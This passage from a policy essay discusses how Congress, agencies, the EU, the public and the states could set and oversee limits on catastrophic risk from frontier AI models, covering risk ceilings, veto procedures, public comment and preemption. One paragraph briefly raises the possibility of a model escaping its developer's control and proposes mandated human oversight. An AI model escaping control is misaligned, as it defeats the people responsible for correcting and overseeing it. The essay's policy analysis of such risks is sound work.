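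The NRC's figure also applies to each plant. If companies released 40 frontier models a year and each could use the full allowance, the total would be 6,800 expected deaths. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among companies. Each company might argue that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger because rivals will release similar ones anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly.

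The hardest part of applying nuclear risk limits to AI is measuring the risk. Engineers can break a reactor accident down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and they have decades of records on how often each fails. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and no test could distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 5,900 from 1 in 59,000. The figure borrowed from nuclear regulation is still useful for showing how permissive the benefit test is. For an event that kills a million people, the benefit test allows a risk about 45 times higher than that figure does.

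### Which harms count

All these calculations count deaths in a single disaster. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, questioned that focus in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks and harms matter. In their view, choosing which harms to measure is already a political decision, and leaving it to AI safety specialists would settle much of the argument before the public heard it.

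The July FRONTIER Act shows how much depends on that choice. Because the act requires the harm to come from a single incident, it would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, or a model that helped fraudsters steal $100 from each of 20 million people in separate scams, for a total of $2 billion. Other laws might cover these harms, but the act itself would set no limit on them.

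One advantage of a narrow definition is that experts can test whether an AI system helps with viruses much more easily than whether it damages public trust. Lazar and Nelson's argument also supports putting the definition in a statute, which elected members have to vote on, but it doesn't show that they should choose a broad definition.

An agency would still make some of these choices when it divided its limit between dangers. The American rocket industry used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The Federal Aviation Administration replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, so an operator can now accept more risk from debris if the other two dangers are small. An AI regulator could likewise set a combined limit for viruses and cyberattacks. But different people may be most exposed to each danger, and those who faced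 the larger one might reasonably object.

### Dividing the decision

In some countries, elected politicians already set a numerical target or limit, which experts apply or advise on. Britain does this for greenhouse gases as well as inflation. Under its Climate Change Act 2008, an expert committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. Ministers then put a limit to a vote in Parliament and explain any departure from the committee's advice.

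Congress could write a ceiling on AI risk into the statute and have the agency turn it into tests. Suppose the ceiling is the borrowed 1 in 5,900 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people, and viruses are the only danger. The agency estimates that 20 untrained people a year will try to make one, and that 4% of them would complete the steps with only a search engine. It also estimates that each person who completes them has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million.

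A model with a ratio of two raises the success rate from 4% to 8%. That adds 0.8 completed attempts a year and raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 1 in 6,250, just under the ceiling. A ratio of 2.5 adds 1.2 completed attempts a year and raises the chance by about 1 in 4,200, which is above the ceiling. The agency would therefore set its limit at a ratio of about two. If it later found that 40 people a year were trying, it would lower the limit to about 1.5. Congress would not have to vote again, because its ceiling would not have changed.

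This arrangement fits Tucker's conditions much better than letting the agency set the tolerance. It also answers the complaint that statutes can't keep up with AI. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes", and a fixed ceiling would still allow this, because the tests under it could change as often as necessary. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, Congress would leave the government to decide how much danger is unacceptable.

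The weakness of a ceiling is that whoever decides how to handle uncertainty can often determine the result. Suppose five teams estimate a model's yearly chance of causing the epidemic at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. The middle estimate is well below the ceiling, but the most worried team's figure pulls the average up to about 1 in 2,200, which is well above it. Statisticians can explain the difference, but the choice between the two is partly about how cautious to be, so Congress should specify in the statute which one the agency must use. The average seems better for limiting expected deaths because it accounts for the chance that the most worried team is right.

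When estimates are this uncertain, it is also unwise to let the ceiling decide every case automatically. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could instead lead to more tests or require a regulator's permission. Congress could keep any model that exceeds the ceiling off the market unless the Commerce Secretary signed a public statement explaining why its benefits justified the extra risk. Voters would then know who had accepted the risk and how large the experts thought it was.

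A ceiling on risk would help much less with loss of control. The agency can at least guess how many people might try to make a virus, but it has no similar basis for estimating the chance that a model escapes its developer's control. Congress might do better to require particular precautions against loss of control, such as a minimum level of human oversight, and to decide for itself whether companies may fully automate AI research.

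The largest obstacle to a statutory ceiling may be that members of Congress would have to vote for it. Anyone who supported a limit of 170 expected deaths a year could face an opponent's advertisement saying they had voted to let AI kill 170 Americans. Congress could make the limit much easier to defend by following the NRC and writing it as 0.1% of the risk people already face from other accidents, which comes to the same number of deaths on the NRC's figures.

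## How could elected bodies and the public hold the regulator to account?

Congress could set a clear limit on risk by statute and still lose control of how the regulator applied it. The regulator would choose the tests and estimate the dangers, often from secret evidence. Judges would hear mostly from companies, and a president who wanted a lenient regulator could appoint one. Other checks would have to come from Congress, the public and the states.

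### What Congress can do after it delegates

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", Congress inspects an agency's work on its own initiative, while in "fire alarms" it waits for someone to complain. They argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and let them help people who are already upset. With AI, most complaints would come from companies whose models the agency had blocked, because outsiders might not know when it had let a dangerous model through.

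An AI statute therefore needs to require the agency to report whether or not anyone complains. The July FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Commerce Secretary to send every emergency order to four committees within three days, with a classified annex if necessary, and to report on the use of the emergency power at least every six months. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so Congress might be the only outside body to learn of a provisional order that lapsed.

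The reporting duty has two gaps, which Congress could fix with a sentence or two of legislation. The duty covers only orders, so the Secretary doesn't have to tell Congress about a warning from an IVO that led to no order. The four committees also don't include the intelligence committees, whose staff have the most experience handling secret evidence.

Oversight hearings seem to do some good. The law professor Brian Feinstein found in 2018 that agencies were less likely to repeat a mistake if Congress had held a hearing on it. Members can hear secret evidence about a model in a closed session, but voters then have to rely on the members' account of it.

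Congress also controls the agency's budget, but cutting it would hurt useful reviews along with needless ones. A more precise tool is a rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to spend money on a named purpose. In the 1990s Congress used riders to stop OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, from issuing a rule on repetitive-strain injuries. But riders can't make an agency do its work well.

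An expiry date forces Congress to look at the agency again, which seems prudent for a technology nobody can forecast. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended CAISI's authorities after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. But a law can also expire without Congress deciding to end it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that regulated security at high-risk chemical plants. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, the programme lapsed, and Congress had still not revived it two years later. If an AI regulator had an expiry date, its opponents could block its renewal in the same way.

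### Vetoes in Washington and Brussels

OSHA issued its rule on repetitive strain in November 2000. Four months later Congress cancelled it, in the first use of the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act lets Congress reject a new rule by a simple majority in each house, and senators can't filibuster the rejection if the Senate acts within about 60 days of session. The president must then sign the rejection, or Congress must override a veto.

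The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn an agency's recent rules, but presidents rarely sign repeals of rules that their own appointees wrote, so the act works almost entirely after the White House changes parties. Congress used it 20 times before 2025 and at least 16 times that year. It wouldn't help against a lenient rule that the current president liked, and it doesn't cover orders against a single company.

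After a rejection, the agency also may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. This is a serious drawback for a computing threshold that has to change with the technology. If Congress rejected a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027, the regulator could not be sure it was allowed to propose 4 × 10²⁵ in 2029.

Congress once had an easier method, the legislative veto. By the early 1980s about 200 statutes contained one, and many let a single house cancel an executive decision. In 1975 the House passed a resolution cancelling an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, and five others remain in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by 7 to 2 in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It held that the resolution was an act of legislation because it changed people's legal rights, and that the Constitution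 requires both houses to pass legislation and present it to the president.

Congress therefore can't let the House alone reject a new AI threshold. But it can require the regulator to submit a rule and wait before applying it, which gives members time to pass a law blocking it. The July FRONTIER Act would in effect do this, since a new threshold could not apply until at least 180 days after the final rule.

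In the European Union, legislators can block some executive decisions without passing a law, which *Chadha* forbids in the United States. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can raise or lower that figure. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Either can block the change alone, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. They can also revoke the Commission's power to change the figure.

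If nobody objects, the new figure stands. This suits a fast-moving field better than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which the regulator could only raise. As CSIS notes, the EU can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk. But under the European method, politicians can accept a controversial number by doing nothing, and voters may struggle to hold anyone responsible.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the power to enforce them followed on August 2, 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models and have the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model was on the market before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to make it comply. The office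 has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether Parliament and the Council can supervise it well.

### Who takes part in rulemaking

The public's main formal opportunity to influence an American regulator is notice and comment, which the July FRONTIER Act would require for every regulation. Anyone may comment, but businesses submit most comments, and Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that only business comments influenced the final rules.

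Later findings are mostly similar. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Companies also had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did before it published a draft. More recently, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that wealthier organizations were more likely to comment on financial rules and to get the wording changed.

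Some of this influence may be deserved, because a comment that exposes a flaw in the virus trial should change the rule no matter who sends it. But nobody would send a correction that favors the other side unless someone paid an expert to find it, which is the argument for the publicly funded advocate discussed earlier.

A large number of comments may not reflect wide public participation, because many can be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. AI makes such campaigns harder to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health proposal. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested could not tell them from comments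 written by humans. Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count how many people support each side, so fake comments need not change a rule, but staff may miss good comments among them.

Secret evidence is a bigger obstacle, because people can't criticize a trial they haven't seen. The regulator could usually publish how many people took part, how it counted successes and what ratio it found, while withholding the laboratory steps. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to publish redacted IVO reports within 30 days of receiving them. The act exempts the government's copies from public-records requests, so a journalist who suspected too much had been redacted couldn't use one to get the full report. A state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

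Open advisory meetings let outsiders hear experts disagree. A 1972 law generally requires committees that advise federal agencies to have balanced membership and meet in public, although they can close a session to protect secrets. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against its advisers in about a fifth of the cases they voted on between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. The agency made the final decision, but the public could see when it departed from the advice. The expert panels that the FRONTIER Act would let advise on IVO licences could work in the same way.

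Lawsuits could help most when the regulator does nothing. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the EPA for missing a statutory deadline, and a similar clause could stop an Under Secretary from quietly postponing the first IVO licences. But a person who sues in federal court has to show a concrete injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the FDA's looser rules on the drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured them. Someone who fears an epidemic that hasn't happened would have similar difficulty showing an injury.

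### Panels and polls

A citizens' panel gives time and evidence to a group of people chosen to resemble the population, then asks for their advice. In November 2023 the British group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI alongside the first international AI safety summit. Its 11 members heard from experts over several days and recommended, among other things, a global body for AI in which citizens would take part. The government had no duty to respond to the recommendations, and 11 people are too few to represent a country.

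In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed a much larger sample, 3,610 registered voters, but without long discussion. It briefed them and presented arguments for and against several proposals. Afterwards 74% favoured a new federal agency for AI, including 68% of Republicans. This is better evidence than a quick poll because respondents had heard the objections, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept.

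A panel of a few hundred ordinary people could consider how high the ceiling on risk should be. Its members might be told that a particular ceiling would allow a 1 in 5,900 chance each year of an event that kills a million people, and hear the best arguments for a higher and a lower figure. Their answer should advise Congress but not bind it, since they would be unelected and voters couldn't remove them. A legislator attacked for supporting a ceiling could still point to ordinary people who had studied the matter and chosen a similar one.

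Polls show that a new regulator would start with little public trust, though the figure depends on the question. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 62% had little or none. Almost as many, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. In March 2025, Pew asked about 3,600 Americans how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% had some or a lot of trust while 47% had little or none. Across the 25 countries in that study, a median of 55% trusted their own country to do so.

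Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlighted a lower figure from an Ipsos survey of about 23,000 people in 30 countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore. Some people probably trust "the United States" more than "the government". None of these questions was about an expert agency, so we can't tell from them whether Americans would trust one more than they trust the politicians who appoint its head.

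### Should states be able to go further?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. If the federal regulator were weak, these state laws would be a check that neither the president nor a captured agency could remove, though Congress could override them.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Obernolte and Trahan likewise argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

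The argument for a federal override of state AI laws is democratic as well as commercial. Most of the leading developers are in California, so a strict Californian law could determine what people in Ohio can use, and Ohioans can't vote out California's legislators. But an override could leave Californians exposed to a danger that their representatives had voted to reduce.

Members of both parties oppose a broad override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum). When the June 2026 draft proposed a three-year moratorium, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the idea (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter"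 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

The July FRONTIER Act's narrower override of state law would have left in place laws on children's safety, consumer protection and the states' own use of AI, but it had no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the override would apply immediately, while the federal market for verifiers would take years to set up. In the meantime, the largest developers' safety measures might have gone unchecked. The November revision preserves stronger state laws, as the coalition led by ARI (2026) had asked in September.

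State laws are a limited substitute for a good federal regulator. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a minimal safety framework. Illinois requires outside audits, but developers pay the auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to make rules for those auditors. Bullock would accept a "one-to-one" trade, in which a federal system replaces only the state laws that do the same job.

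The evidence that state laws have created a harmful patchwork is also weak. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar. California generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a company can generally meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and the moderate ones passed. Legislators in California and New York dropped mandatory outside audits, but Illinois adopted them, so Congress can see how they work there before requiring them nationwide.

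Licensing would be different, because one state's refusal could keep a model from the whole country if the developer found it too hard to block users in that state. A reasonable division would let states add duties to disclose, audit and report, but leave decisions to halt a model to the federal government. States could also help enforce federal law. The July bill would let their attorneys general receive IVO reports and sue the largest developers for breaking the verification rules. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold, so an administration friendly to the developer could sue first and settle cheaply.

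### A threshold change from draft to final rule

Suppose Congress lets the regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it. New evidence then suggests that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can be as dangerous as those the law already covers, so the regulator wants to halve the threshold from 10²⁶.

Under existing practice and the July text, a rule could take 510 days to go from draft to taking effect. The White House can spend 90 days reviewing the draft. Public comments might then take 60 days, the regulator's answers another 90, and White House review of the final version up to 90 more. The rule would take effect 180 days later. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every six months, a threshold that was right when the regulator drafted it would be about seven times too high by the time it took effect.

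A statute could shorten this without removing the main checks, as in the following design.

| Step | Time added to an ordinary change | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator publishes its finding, sends secret evidence to Congress and puts any White House comments in a public file | 30 days | 3 days |
| The public comments, and outside experts hold an open meeting in the same period | 60 days | Deferred |
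| The regulator answers the comments and issues the final rule | 60 days | Deferred |
| The rule waits while Congress considers it | 60 days | Deferred |
| Courts hear lawsuits | None, unless a judge pauses the rule | None, unless a judge pauses the rule |
| Total | 210 days | 3 days |

After 210 days the threshold would be about twice as high as it should be, instead of seven times, and the regulator could allow for that by proposing a lower figure at the start. The design leaves out a citizens' panel because setting a computation threshold is mostly a matter of measurement. A panel would be more useful to Congress when it reviewed the ceiling on risk.

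The emergency column matters because the Secretary's emergency orders would apply only to frontier models. If researchers found that a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations raised the virus ratio to 3, the Secretary could not suspend it until the threshold for frontier models was lowered. American law already lets agencies issue a rule without advance public comment for "good cause", and the Congressional Review Act lets such a rule take effect at once.

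The regulator must still complete the steps it deferred, and agencies don't always do this voluntarily. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had often asked for comments after issuing a major rule without first publishing a draft, but had failed to respond in about a third of those cases. An emergency threshold should therefore expire after 240 days unless the regulator has completed the ordinary procedure. A regulator that began the procedure on the first day would finish with a month to spare.

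Because the emergency threshold would expire, a company that wanted the old threshold back would have a reason to delay. Congress could let a judge extend the emergency threshold once, for 60 days, if the regulator had kept to its timetable and someone else had caused the delay. Congress should also exempt thresholds from the ban on "substantially the same" rules, so that after a vote against one number, the regulator could still propose another when the evidence changed.
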